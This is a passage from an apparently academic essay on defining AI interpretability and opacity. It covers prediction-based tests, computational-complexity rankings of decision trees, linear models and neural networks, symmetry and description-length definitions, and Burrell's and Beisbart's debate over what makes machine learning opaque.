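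An explanation can also improve predictions of a model's answers by giving information about the task instead of the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had a language model predict how three other models would answer questions about a passage. One of the three was a Llama model, which wrote step-by-step reasoning before its answer. Seeing this reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24 percentage points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18 points. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from information about the passage.

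Mayne and colleagues tested whether the improvement reflects information about the particular model by replacing its explanations with those from different models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better, but the difference was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points out of a total gain of about 30 to 36. So some of the improvement reflects information about the particular model, but most of it doesn't seem to.

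### Understanding without prediction

Someone can also understand a model well without being able to predict it. An engineer who wrote every line of a chess program may know exactly how it searches for moves and scores positions, yet be unable to predict its next move. If they could always predict its moves without running it, they could play as well as the program. The same applies to any model that people use because it is more accurate than they are, since anyone who could predict all its outputs could be just as accurate.

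Language models are also hard to predict because they often choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who always knew the most likely answer of one model, Qwen3-32B, would still achieve only 78% of the possible gain. Understanding the model better wouldn't help with the remaining 22%, which is due to randomness.

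A defender of the prediction test could require a person to predict only a model's general behaviour, as the philosophers' test does. The chess engineer would then only need to know that the program will usually take an undefended queen, and a person could predict how often a random model will give each answer. This weaker test deals with the counterexamples, but it is vaguer, because someone has to decide which general predictions matter.

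### Models too large for anyone to simulate

Nobody can work through millions of weights by hand, so every large network fails the simulatability test. That result is right in the clear cases, but it makes the test useless for comparing large networks, since one with ten million weights fails as completely as one with ten billion. If people could use a computer, every model with published weights would pass, because anyone could run it and get its output.

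Murdoch and colleagues fall back on modularity, which requires only that people can interpret meaningful parts of the model independently. Their example is the pneumonia model, which had 46 inputs, too many for a doctor to combine in their head, but was a sum of separate curves and of heatmaps for pairs of inputs. Researchers found the misleading effect of asthma by looking at one piece at a time. A person who understands every piece may still be unable to predict the total. Modularity helps only if the pieces mean something to the reader, and a single weight in a deep network usually doesn't.

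Another response is to have a machine make the predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a test in which the predictor is a trained network with the same architecture as the model under study. It cites earlier evidence that scores from such tests correlate with people's ratings of how useful explanations are. But in Hong and Roth's yes/no experiment, the language model used in place of people agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time.

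When a model stands in for the person making predictions, the choice of model can reverse the result. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested five predictor models of different strengths and found that training models to explain their own unusual behaviour produced explanations that helped the weak predictors and hurt the strong ones. The trained models gave confident, specific accounts that were often wrong. A claim that these explanations make a model predictable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the predictor, and a machine's success at prediction doesn't show that people understand the model.

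### A definition or a measurement?

Prediction tests do well on several of the seven criteria. They allow for degrees of interpretability, and they can show that a claim of interpretability is false, as happened with the eight-input apartment model. They can also be specific to an audience, provided researchers test the people they care about. Biran and Cotton's definition is closer to what most people mean by interpretability, but researchers can't use it to measure interpretability until someone specifies what it means to understand a cause.

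The main problem with defining interpretability as successful prediction is that people can predict a model's output for other reasons, such as knowing the right answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues treat prediction as one of several effects of interpretability, though they also write that user behaviour should define what counts as interpretable. Their results make that definition difficult to apply. Showing people the weights of the two-input model made them better at predicting it and, in some experiments, worse at correcting its mistakes. We would have to choose which behaviour counts before we could say whether the weights made the model more interpretable.

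It seems better to treat a person's ability to predict a model as evidence of interpretability, and to look for other evidence too. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a way to do this that would also help engineers choose a design. They imagine a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and people's performance in the cells. One cell might record how well a decision tree with fewer than four levels helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. Researchers could then use statistical analysis to look for the factors that make a method work across many tasks. Filling in the table would take a lot of work, because every cell requires its own experiment in a real application.

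## Can interpretability be defined mathematically?

Experiments with people are slow, and their results depend on the participants and the task. A mathematical definition would let anyone assess a model's interpretability without recruiting participants. The most developed attempt comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation it takes to solve a problem.

### Three questions about a decision

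*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) starts from questions people ask about a model's decisions. It covers models, like the loan rule, whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no.

The minimum change required is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to reverse the decision. A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other inputs are, and the aim is to find the smallest such set. Counting completions means fixing some inputs and counting how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval.

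For the loan rule, we can find the first two answers by hand:

| High income | Missed payment | Decision | Smallest change that reverses it | Smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | reject | income (1 input) | low income |
| 0 | 1 | reject | income and missed payment (2 inputs) | low income, or the missed payment |
| 1 | 0 | approve | either input (1 input) | high income and no missed payment |
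| 1 | 1 | reject | missed payment (1 input) | the missed payment |

The applicant with a low income and a missed payment must change both to get the loan, because either problem alone guarantees rejection. So the reader of the tree, who blames the low income, and the reader of the score, who blames the missed payment, are both right. When we count completions, one of the two possible applicants with a high income gets a loan, and neither of the two with a low income does.

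The tree, the score and the network compute the same function, so these answers are the same for all three, but the work needed to find them depends on how the model represents that function. Barceló and colleagues compare whole classes of models, such as all decision trees or all neural networks, by how much work this takes.

### Ranking models by difficulty

A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A yes/no problem is in NP if a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. For example, if someone claims that changing five particular inputs would reverse a network's decision, we can check by running the network once, but finding those five inputs may be much harder.

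The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

Barceló and colleagues call one class of models strictly more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if answering the question for the first class is a problem in complexity class K<sub>1</sub>, answering it for the second is at least as hard as every problem in a class K<sub>2</sub>, and K<sub>1</sub> is strictly contained in K<sub>2</sub>.

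For a decision tree, the minimum change is easy to find. A computer counts how many of the applicant's answers differ from those on the path to each endpoint with the opposite decision, and the smallest count is the minimum change. In the loan tree, only one endpoint approves, and the applicant with a low income and a missed payment differs from its path on both questions, so the minimum change is two answers.

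For a linear model, the computer ranks the inputs by how strongly each one supports the current decision, then changes the strongest first. With 5,000 inputs, it only has to sort 5,000 numbers.

Neither method works for neural networks, because the effect of changing one input can depend on all the others. Networks can compute any logical formula. For example, a node that computes max(0, 1 − x) turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, which is logical negation. Finding the minimum change for a network is therefore NP-complete.

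Barceló and colleagues' full results are below. Their decision diagrams are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin, and their perceptrons are linear models with a cut-off.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete |
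| Is a given set of inputs sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A problem is in coNP if its "no" answers are easy to check. To show that a set of inputs isn't sufficient, we only need one way of filling in the other inputs that changes the decision, but to show that it is sufficient, we must rule out every such way. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a network also requires searching through many possible sets, which puts the problem in the harder class Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>. The class #P contains counting problems, which researchers believe are harder still.

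The results mostly agree with common opinion. Decision diagrams do better than networks on every question, and linear models do better than networks on every question except counting, where the two tie.

These classes can't separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues use a finer theory to show that, for the minimum-change question, networks with 3t + 3 layers are more interpretable than networks with 9t + 27 layers, for any whole number t ≥ 1. For example, networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36. The result covers only networks whose weights have few digits, and it depends on another unproved assumption about complexity classes.

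The main table also depends on the unproved assumption that P and NP are different. If they were the same, every entry except the #P ones would be in P. The question was still open in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence that they differ at 96%. He lowered it from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that some NP-complete problems take exponential time, then raised it after both companies proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The refutation does not change the ranking, which needs only P ≠ NP and similar assumptions, but some NP-complete questions may be easier than researchers believed in 2020.

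### Why trees and linear models come out unranked

One question is easier to answer for trees, and another is easier for linear models. Linear models make it easier to find the smallest sufficient reason, the smallest set of inputs that settles the decision. Each input makes a separate contribution to the score, so a computer can fix the inputs in order of contribution until the rest can no longer change the decision. In a tree, the importance of an input depends on the branch, so there is no such order to follow. A computer can quickly check whether any one set of inputs is sufficient, but it may have to check an enormous number of sets.

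Counting the kinds of applicant a model approves is easier with a tree than with a linear model. Each endpoint of a tree covers a known number of kinds, so the computer adds up the numbers for the endpoints that approve. The loan tree has one such endpoint, which covers one of the four kinds of applicant. With a linear model, the computer has to count how many combinations of weights reach the cut-off, and there may be no fast way to do this.

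Counting the completions of a linear model is hard when its weights are very precise. Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can count the completions quickly if the weights are small whole numbers, and can quickly get a good approximation whatever the weights are. Under standard assumptions, neither is true of networks. So linear models have an advantage over networks in counting, though the table doesn't show it.

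The definition does not rank trees against linear models, because neither does better on every question. This seems right, given Räz's argument that people understand the two in different ways.

### Later results make the ranking less tidy

Barceló and colleagues ask about single decisions. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) also ask which inputs are enough to determine the output in every possible case. The loan rule needs both inputs, because each one changes the decision for at least one applicant.

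For trees, this global question is in P, even though the same question about one applicant is NP-complete. A single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, but only one minimal set of inputs works for all cases, and a computer can find it by discarding unnecessary inputs one at a time. For linear models, the global question is harder than the one about a single applicant. A computer must determine whether any combination of the other inputs brings the score close enough to the cut-off for a given input to matter. This makes the question coNP-complete, as it is for neural networks, so linear models are no more interpretable than networks under this definition when judged on this question.

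The ranking changes again if we allow some uncertainty. Suppose all four kinds of loan applicant are equally common, and consider the one with a low income and no missed payment, whom the lender rejects. A randomly chosen applicant gets the same decision three times in four if we fix nothing, but only one time in two if we fix "no missed payment". Fixing more information can therefore make the decision less certain, so a computer can't rely on discarding inputs one at a time.

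The average over all four applicants, by contrast, rises from 0.625 with nothing fixed to 0.75 with either input fixed and 1 with both. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that fixing another input never lowers this average. As a result, if the average is taken over a fixed dataset, a computer can find in polynomial time a set from which no input can be dropped, even for a neural network. The definition therefore doesn't separate networks from trees when it uses the average. For a single decision, the same task is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for trees.

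It can also be computationally hard to answer questions about models that people consider interpretable. In a generalised additive model, where each input has its own curve, finding the minimum change requires knowing how far each curve can move the total. If every input has only a few possible values, a computer can try them all. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that with continuous inputs, the difficulty depends on the curves. The problem stays in P for smooth curves made from simple polynomials, but it is NP-complete if each curve is a small neural network or a collection of trees.

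Combining models can make the questions harder too. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles, in which several models vote. Many questions stay easy for an ensemble of a few trees but are already hard for an ensemble of two linear models. Suppose one linear model accepts only if a total is at least some target, and the other accepts only if the same total is at most that target. Both accept only when the inputs add up to exactly the target, and finding such inputs is a well-known NP-complete problem.

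Software usually looks for a change that reverses the decision but doesn't guarantee that it is the smallest one. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) proves that in several settings, even finding a change guaranteed to be within a fixed multiple of the smallest is computationally hard.

### Where is the person?

The complexity definition does not account for the person who reads the answer. The linear model with 5,000 inputs scores well on sufficient reasons, but its smallest sufficient reason for a decision could be a list of 2,000 inputs. A developer could also rename every input V1, V2 and so on without affecting the ranking. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that most definitions of interpretability refer to people, and they don't claim that theirs is the right one. They describe their work as a study of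 how well a formal notion of interpretability agrees with common beliefs about the subjective notion.

The definition also doesn't measure the interpretability of individual models. Complexity classes describe how the worst-case work grows as models get larger, so they can't be used to determine whether a tree with three questions is more interpretable than one with 300. The one-node loan network belongs to the lowest-ranked class, although anyone can read it. Similarly, a loan officer could easily understand two linear models with three inputs each, despite the hardness result for pairs of linear models.

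Still, hardness results also apply to people. If no computer can find the smallest change in a reasonable time, a loan officer can't either. The reverse doesn't follow, since a computer may quickly produce an answer that nobody understands. Hardness results can also guide the choice of model. A lender that has to tell rejected applicants the smallest change that would get them approved has a reason to use one linear model instead of two that vote.

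### Matching the model to its user

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, include the user in their definition. They argue that a definition should be actionable, meaning that researchers can derive concrete rules from it for building and using models. In their view, this requires defining interpretability in terms of symmetries, which are transformations that leave some property unchanged, as a quarter turn leaves a square looking the same. They hypothesise that four are enough.

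Inference equivariance formalizes the requirement that a user be able to predict the model. It uses a translation from the model's variables into the user's terms, and a set of mental models, which are the rules the user can reason with. We can then get from an input to a decision in two ways. We can run the model and translate its output, or translate the input and have the user apply a mental model. Inference equivariance holds if both routes give the same result for every input. In mathematical terms, the diagram of the two routes then commutes.

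Suppose the loan model's inputs are x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, which we translate as "high income" and "missed a payment". A loan officer might use rule A, "approve anyone with a high income and no missed payment", or rule B, "approve anyone with a high income".

| x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> | Model's output, translated | Inputs, translated | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | reject | low income, nothing missed | reject | reject |
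| 0, 1 | reject | low income, payment missed | reject | reject |
| 1, 0 | approve | high income, nothing missed | approve | approve |
| 1, 1 | reject | high income, payment missed | reject | approve |

The diagram commutes for rule A but not for rule B, which gives a different result in the last row. The model passes if at least one of the officer's mental models works, so it passes for any officer who can use rule A. It fails for an officer who can only use rules about a single input, because none of those rules works. A bad translation also stops the diagram from commuting. If someone swapped the labels of the two inputs, rule A would give the wrong decision in the second and third rows.

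Barbiero and colleagues consider this symmetry necessary but not sufficient. One problem is that the table quickly becomes too large to check. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2<sup>100</sup> possible values, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Information invariance deals with this by requiring a compact summary of the input that keeps everything relevant to the output. In symbols, if X is the input, Y the output and Z the summary, then

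I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X), with H(Z) much smaller than H(X),

where I measures how much one variable tells us about another and H measures how much information a variable contains. For example, if a loan application has thirty yes/no entries but the model uses only income and missed payments, a summary of those two reduces the table from over a billion rows to four.

Concept-closure invariance requires a translation that preserves meaning. Everything that fits a description in the model's terms must also fit its translation. Translating "black" into French as "noir" passes this test, but translating it as "un" (one) doesn't. In the loan model, if the software records a missed payment after one day but officers only call a payment missed after thirty, the translation fails even though both use the same words. This symmetry also excludes a decision tree that splits on individual pixels, because a single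 pixel means nothing to the user.

Structural invariance requires the model to be of a type that the user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a student who can reason only about linear models and a researcher who can also reason about quadratic ones. Only the researcher can understand how a quadratic model behaves. Likewise, if doctors need a risk score that always rises with each risk factor, an unrestricted deep network isn't interpretable for them, however accurate it is.

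On this definition, a model is interpretable if it satisfies all four symmetries. An engineer can use them as instructions to find a compact summary, express it in concepts the user has, and limit how those concepts can combine. This is more guidance than most definitions give. But like the insurance definition, it only classifies models as interpretable or not, and doesn't measure how interpretable they are.

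The conditions also seem to count some opaque models as interpretable. Once there is an adequate summary, Barbiero and colleagues allow us to ignore the original inputs when we check the model. Suppose a deep network turns thousands of account details into a single concept, "creditworthy", and the lender approves everyone who has it. The summary is compact, officers know what the word means, and the final step is very simple, but nobody can say why the network considers a particular applicant creditworthy. We could also apply the conditions to the network's first step, but that would exclude many concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then base their output only on those. Barbiero and colleagues use these models as an example of good practice.

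### Who supplies the mental models?

Barbiero and colleagues take the properties of the user's mental models as "given", but an earlier proposal shows that these properties are hard to identify.

Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, define interpretability as a relation between two systems that process information. One system is interpretable by the other, for a given input, if their outputs differ by less than a small amount δ. If we can see inside both systems, each intermediate result of the first must also match a step in the second. The degree of interpretability is the share of inputs for which this holds. For example, an officer who uses rule B matches the loan model's output on three of the four inputs, so the model's degree of interpretability for that officer is 3/4. Unlike the four symmetries, this definition allows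 comparisons of interpretability.

But Pan and Zhang concede that they can't apply the definition directly when the second system is a person. Someone might recognise a handwritten 4 as an angle crossed by a vertical line, as a stroke joined to a plus sign, or at a glance with no conscious steps. There may be infinitely many such processes, and researchers know too little about them to write them down. So Pan and Zhang train the network one layer at a time, show a user what each node responds to, and ask whether that is meaningful. In practice, the user decides what is interpretable, and the formal definition only describes what an ideal check would establish.

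Barbiero and colleagues anticipate the objection that interpretability depends too much on the user to have a universal mathematical definition. They reply that three of their four symmetries refer explicitly to a user. That is a fair defense of the formula, but applying it would still require experiments with people to find out which rules loan officers can use, and a mathematical definition was supposed to avoid such experiments.

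### Is a shorter model more interpretable?

Gambhir and colleagues compare interpretability to description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. This is an analogy, not a formal definition, but it fits many clear cases. The loan rule takes one line of code, while a rule with thirty yes/no inputs and no pattern would need a table of over a billion decisions, or about 134 megabytes.

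If we define interpretability by description length, we have to choose whether to measure the function a model computes or the model as written. The plain and padded loan networks compute the same function, so the shortest program for that function is the same for both. The padded network counts as less interpretable only if we measure the model as written. The shortest program is also impossible to compute in general. We can prove that a model has a short description by producing one, but we usually can't prove that no shorter one exists.

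It is also unclear whether parameter values should count toward the length of a model's description. If we leave them out, as Gambhir and colleagues' emphasis on form suggests, a network with billions of weights can have a short description, because its layers repeat the same few operations. If we include them, the network's description is very long, as it should be, but each extra digit of the gravitational constant makes Newton's law of gravitation slightly less interpretable.

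A more basic problem is that short programs can be obscure. Suppose a lender starts with the number 1 and, for each new applicant, multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. The lender approves the applicant if the result is 8 or more. The first nine results are 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9 and 0, so the lender approves the first three applicants, rejects the fourth, approves the next four and rejects the ninth. The rule fits in a sentence and anyone can work through it, but it's hard to see any pattern in the decisions. Some pseudo-random number generators work the same way, with much larger numbers.

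Long descriptions can also be easier to read than short ones. Comments and descriptive names, such as "missed payments in the last year" instead of V17, make code longer but easier to understand. A list of 200 plain lending rules may be longer than a compressed program that makes the same decisions, but a loan officer can look up the rule that applies to an applicant.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Switching languages adds at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a huge program but can exceed the entire length of a small one. A language could even describe a particular deep network with a single symbol. To prevent this, we could measure length in a language of terms and operations that the audience already understands. A loan officer's language might include "missed payment" and "unless", but not remainders after division by 16. This would measure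 readability better, but to write the language down, we would first need to know how loan officers think.

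## Is opacity the mismatch between optimisation and human reasoning?

The mathematical definitions either left out the person who reads the model or needed a description of how that person thinks. Other researchers ask why the reader finds the model hard to understand. The best-known answer is Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'*, which traces one form of opacity to a mismatch between how optimisation sets a model's parameters and how people reason.

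### Burrell's three forms of opacity

Burrell writes about systems that sort people or messages, such as spam filters, fraud detectors and credit scores. She distinguishes three forms of opacity by their source, and Fleisher uses the same three. The first is deliberate secrecy, as when a lender hides its formula from competitors or from applicants who might game it. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people can't read code. The third affects even people who have the code and can read it, because it stems from the mismatch between optimisation in many dimensions and what Burrell calls "human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation".

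Each input to a model adds a dimension. The loan rule has two inputs, so we can draw it. The four kinds of applicant are the corners of a square, and the cut-off is a line that separates the approved corner from the other three. With 5,000 inputs, nobody can draw it, but gradient descent works the same way, with more weights to change.

One of Burrell's examples is a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. Its inputs give the brightness of each pixel, and its outputs stand for the digits. A hidden layer of nodes sits between them, and each node combines the pixels using its own weights. If we had to explain how we recognise a 7, we might mention a horizontal bar and a diagonal line. Burrell looked at a picture of the hidden layer and found that the network hadn't divided the task into steps like detecting these. Training only rewards a network for reducing its error, so a node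 that responds to a scatter of unrelated pixels is as good as one that detects a bar if it reduces the error as much.

Optimisation sometimes produces parts that people can recognise, such as the edge detectors in image models. So the mismatch may be larger in one network than in another, and people have to inspect the networks to find out.

Burrell's other example is a spam filter that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in an email. Suppose "our" adds 0.5, "click" adds 0.4 and "meeting" subtracts 0.6, and the filter blocks any email that scores over 0.8. It blocks "click our link", which scores 0.9, and also "link our click", because word order doesn't affect the score. Burrell points out that people instead recognise spam by its genre, such as the phishing message or the letter about a Nigerian fortune.

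The digit network and the spam filter are hard to understand in different ways. What the digit network does is hard to follow. Anyone can follow the spam filter by looking up the weights and adding them, as with the loan score, but nobody can see why "our" should count against an email.

### Rules too complex to follow and rules that make no sense

The lawyers' version of this distinction comes from Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. They call a model inscrutable if its rules are too complex, numerous and interdependent for people to comprehend. They call it nonintuitive if the relationships it relies on make no sense to people, even when the rules themselves are clear. A model can have either problem without the other, as these lending rules show:

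| | Makes intuitive sense | Makes no intuitive sense |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to follow** | Reject anyone who has missed a payment | Reject anyone who typed their name in capitals |
| **Too complex to follow** | Thousands of interacting rules, each about income or debt | A network that combines thousands of details, including typing habits |

The two problems need different remedies. Selbst and Barocas argue that an inscrutable model needs a sensible description of its rules. Such a description wouldn't help with the rule about capital letters, which is already as simple as it could be. An applicant who complains about that rule wants to know why the lender uses it. Selbst and Barocas say that to answer, we need to explain how the model was developed as well as the model itself. The lender might have to say where its records came from and why it let the model use typing habits.

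They also explain why people tend to treat the two problems as one. When we learn what a rule is, we usually rely on intuition to judge whether it is good. Intuition is a poor guide here, because people often value machine learning for finding relationships that nobody would have guessed.

Burrell's mismatch covers both models that are too big for human-scale reasoning and models that use words and pixels in ways that mean nothing to us. We therefore can't tell from the mismatch alone whether a model needs a simpler description or a justification.

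### Knowing every step

The philosopher Paul Humphreys had earlier defined opacity for computer simulations. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, describes this definition as the earliest and most frequently cited. In Humphreys's 2009 version, a process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at time t if at t X doesn't know all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process. It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

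The small loan model isn't opaque to anyone who has read it. The linear model with 5,000 inputs takes almost 14 hours to work through for each applicant, so it might still be opaque to a loan officer after a few hours but not after two days. If a language model performs 100 billion multiplications for each word it writes, a person doing one multiplication per second would need over 3,000 years to follow the production of a single word. If every multiplication is relevant, the model is essentially opaque to people, though it might not be to an agent that could calculate faster.

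According to Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, the weak point of the definition is whether every multiplication is relevant. If we divide a simulation into a few large steps, a scientist can know them all, and the simulation isn't opaque. If we divide it into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it's doubtful that each addition matters. The same goes for a neural network, which we can describe as a dozen layers or as billions of weights.

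*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) takes the view that the relevant elements depend on who wants to know, and argues that for many people a model's parameters are the wrong ones. It allows that some people need explanations in terms of hardware, and others in terms of objects, colours, persons or intentions. Beisbart thinks this makes opacity too dependent on people's interests, because a process couldn't then be opaque to someone who didn't care about any of its elements.

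Juan Durán and Nico Formanek propose a clearer version of Humphreys's definition, in which a simulation is opaque if nobody can check all its steps by hand. Beisbart replies with a thought experiment about a super-scientist called Susan, who knows every relevant computation in a simulation and has checked them all. She may know that a variable rose above 1 at one step, and what values the other variables had at the step before, without grasping that those values explain the rise. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one of those values had been different.

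Susan would have the same trouble with Burrell's digit network. She could know the value of every node for a particular 7 and still not know which stroke to change to make the network read it as a 1. So even knowing every step isn't enough for understanding.

### Beisbart's definition

Beisbart concludes that we should define opacity by the difficulty itself. He counts an application of a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose, and the method as opaque to the extent that its typical applications are. These scientists have just built the system and run it for the first time, so they know its variables and code. The definition therefore excludes difficulty caused by secrecy or technical illiteracy and covers only the difficulty that remains for experts.

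The word "difficult" also distinguishes opacity from ignorance. A loan officer who has never looked at the two-input score doesn't know how it works, but nothing prevents them from finding out. And because difficult doesn't mean impossible, people can sometimes overcome opacity.

To show why experts struggle, Beisbart uses a climate simulation that predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists could explain this number by describing the computer's circuits, its computations, or the simulated ocean and atmosphere. Only the last kind is within human reach, and scientists can usually learn it. They know the starting conditions and the equations, and can test whether the program solves them properly. But to understand the result, they would also have to know how it would change if, say, the model treated clouds differently, which is extremely hard to work out.

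Many neural networks have nothing comparable to the simulated ocean. *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart, 2026) argues that researchers struggle with machine learning partly because they have no informative higher-level descriptions of the models. Beisbart accepts that Humphreys's kind of opacity also contributes, at least for some models, but denies that it is the only cause.

One objection is that scientists can find out what would happen by changing the simulation and running it again. Beisbart replies that this takes a lot of computing time, about four hours to simulate a single month with a low-resolution version of the climate model. His reply works less well for machine learning, because a lender can change one detail of an application and get the new decision in a fraction of a second.

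He also replies that repeated runs mostly teach people rough tendencies, such as whether rainfall rises or falls as another quantity increases. This reply applies better to machine learning models. A lender's model with 5,000 inputs has more than 12 million pairs of inputs that the lender could change together, and a separate answer for each pair wouldn't amount to understanding how the inputs interact.

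### One cause, many effects

Beisbart calls definitions like Humphreys's "etiological", because they build the cause of a difficulty into the meaning of the word. He thinks this would make sense only if people had trouble understanding simulations for a single reason, and they have several. The mismatch definition has this problem and also the reverse one, since a single cause can have several effects. We can state the full objection as follows:

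1. On the mismatch definition, a model is opaque if and only if optimisation has set its parameters in a way that doesn't match human reasoning.
2. Opacity is a barrier to understanding the model.
3. The mismatch can have other effects, such as brittle behaviour (failure after small changes in circumstances), surprising errors and higher upkeep costs.
4. These effects can occur without a barrier to understanding. So a model can have the mismatch and not be opaque.
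5. Barriers to understanding can have other causes, such as secrecy. So a model can be opaque and not have the mismatch.
6. Therefore, the mismatch is not the same thing as opacity.

Either of the two conclusions about separate cases would refute the definition. The one about secrecy is easy to establish. If a lender keeps the two-input loan rule secret, applicants can't understand why they were rejected, even though the rule matches human reasoning perfectly.

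A model can have the mismatch without being opaque. Suppose a lender trains a decision tree on records with thousands of possible inputs, and the best predictor of repayment is whether the applicant gave a landline number. The optimised tree checks only that. No loan officer would have chosen this test, and it will stop working as reliable borrowers give up their landlines. It will also reject some people with excellent records. But anyone can follow the tree and say exactly what would change its decision.

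Someone might still call this tree opaque because nobody can see why landlines should matter. "Opaque" would then mean nonintuitive in Selbst and Barocas's sense. We can use the word that way, but doing so singles out one effect of the mismatch, and the mismatch alone is no reason to choose that effect.

A network that reads postcodes may work reliably for years without anyone understanding its weights. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) draws a related distinction between understanding the causal structure of a model's decisions and that structure being right about the world. Its example is a model that judges whether the number in a coloured picture is odd or even, using two concepts, number and colour. If the model relied on colour, a user could understand it completely and see that it was wrong.

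Some effects of the mismatch may depend on each other. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, argues that opacity makes it harder to learn from failures. After a plane crash, investigators work backwards from the wreckage and the flight recorder. After a failure that involves a language model, they may be able to tell how its output contributed, but not which instructions or internal states produced it. If he is right, the mismatch raises upkeep costs partly by making models opaque. Opacity would still be one effect of the mismatch among others.

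The definition becomes nearly circular if "mismatch" means only that people can't follow what optimisation has produced. This reading would save the definition from the example of the one-question tree, which has no mismatch in this sense because people can follow it. But a model would then be opaque if people can't understand it as a result of optimisation, and we would still need to know what it is to understand a model. So the mismatch is either a separate fact about the model, which may or may not make it opaque, or a new name for the difficulty we wanted to define.

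Beisbart compares the opacity of machine learning to a set of symptoms that still need a diagnosis. The comparison helps show when it's reasonable to define something by its cause. Doctors define tuberculosis by the bacterium that causes it, but it would be a mistake to define a cough that way, since many people who carry the bacterium don't cough and most coughs have other causes. In ordinary use, "opaque" is more like "coughing" than "tuberculosis", because it describes a problem without specifying the cause.

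### How this differs from Krishnan's objection

Krishnan also criticises the language of opacity, but her argument differs from the one about causes and effects. She argues that words like "opacity" are too imprecise to check a definition against. If she is right, we can't tell whether the mismatch is the same thing as opacity.

The numbered argument makes the stronger claim that we can tell whether opacity is this mismatch, and that it isn't. This requires "understanding a model" to be clear enough for us to recognise a model that people understand but can't rely on. Anyone who thinks "understanding" is too vague for that can't consistently use the argument. Beisbart's objection to etiological definitions is more similar to this argument.

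Krishnan advises pursuing the goals of interpretability directly, which fits the argument well. If the mismatch has several effects, a lender can test for brittleness or surprising errors without first making its model understandable.

### Was Burrell defining opacity?

There are good reasons to think Burrell never meant the mismatch as a definition of opacity, and if she didn't, the argument is unfair to her. She presents it as one of three forms of opacity, alongside secrecy and technical illiteracy, so it can't define opacity in general. She separates the three to match each with a remedy. Secrecy might call for regulation or an outside audit, and technical illiteracy for education, but these remedies wouldn't be enough if trained experts with full access still couldn't understand the model.

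She also describes the effect before its causes. On her first page, in a passage Beisbart quotes, she writes that people who receive a classification rarely have "any concrete sense of how or why" the algorithm arrived at it. She then asks why, and gives the three forms as her answer. Beisbart thinks his own definition fits the quoted passage extremely well.

Others have read Burrell in much the same way. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, turn her three forms of opacity into three causes of a single problem. They call it access opacity, meaning that people have limited access to the elements that matter for explaining, predicting or controlling a system. The causes are the designers' disclosure policies, the person's background knowledge, and the system's complexity. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) likewise takes opacity to mean difficulty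 of understanding, and cites Burrell for the sources of that difficulty.

So the argument refutes a definition that someone could easily take from Burrell's article, but not the article itself. A fair criticism of Burrell is that her third form of opacity combines complexity with a lack of intuitive sense, and these two difficulties may need different remedies.

Beisbart describes two ways to tidy up the term "opacity". It could cover all the difficulties people have with machine learning, or only the one specific problem that does most to explain them. If researchers agreed to call the mismatch "opacity", their usage would not be incorrect. But a secret loan formula would then no longer count as opaque, while the landline tree would. Beisbart also warned in 2021 that people who give the word a special meaning tend to slip back into the ordinary one, as has already happened in the debate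 over simulations.

### A repaired definition

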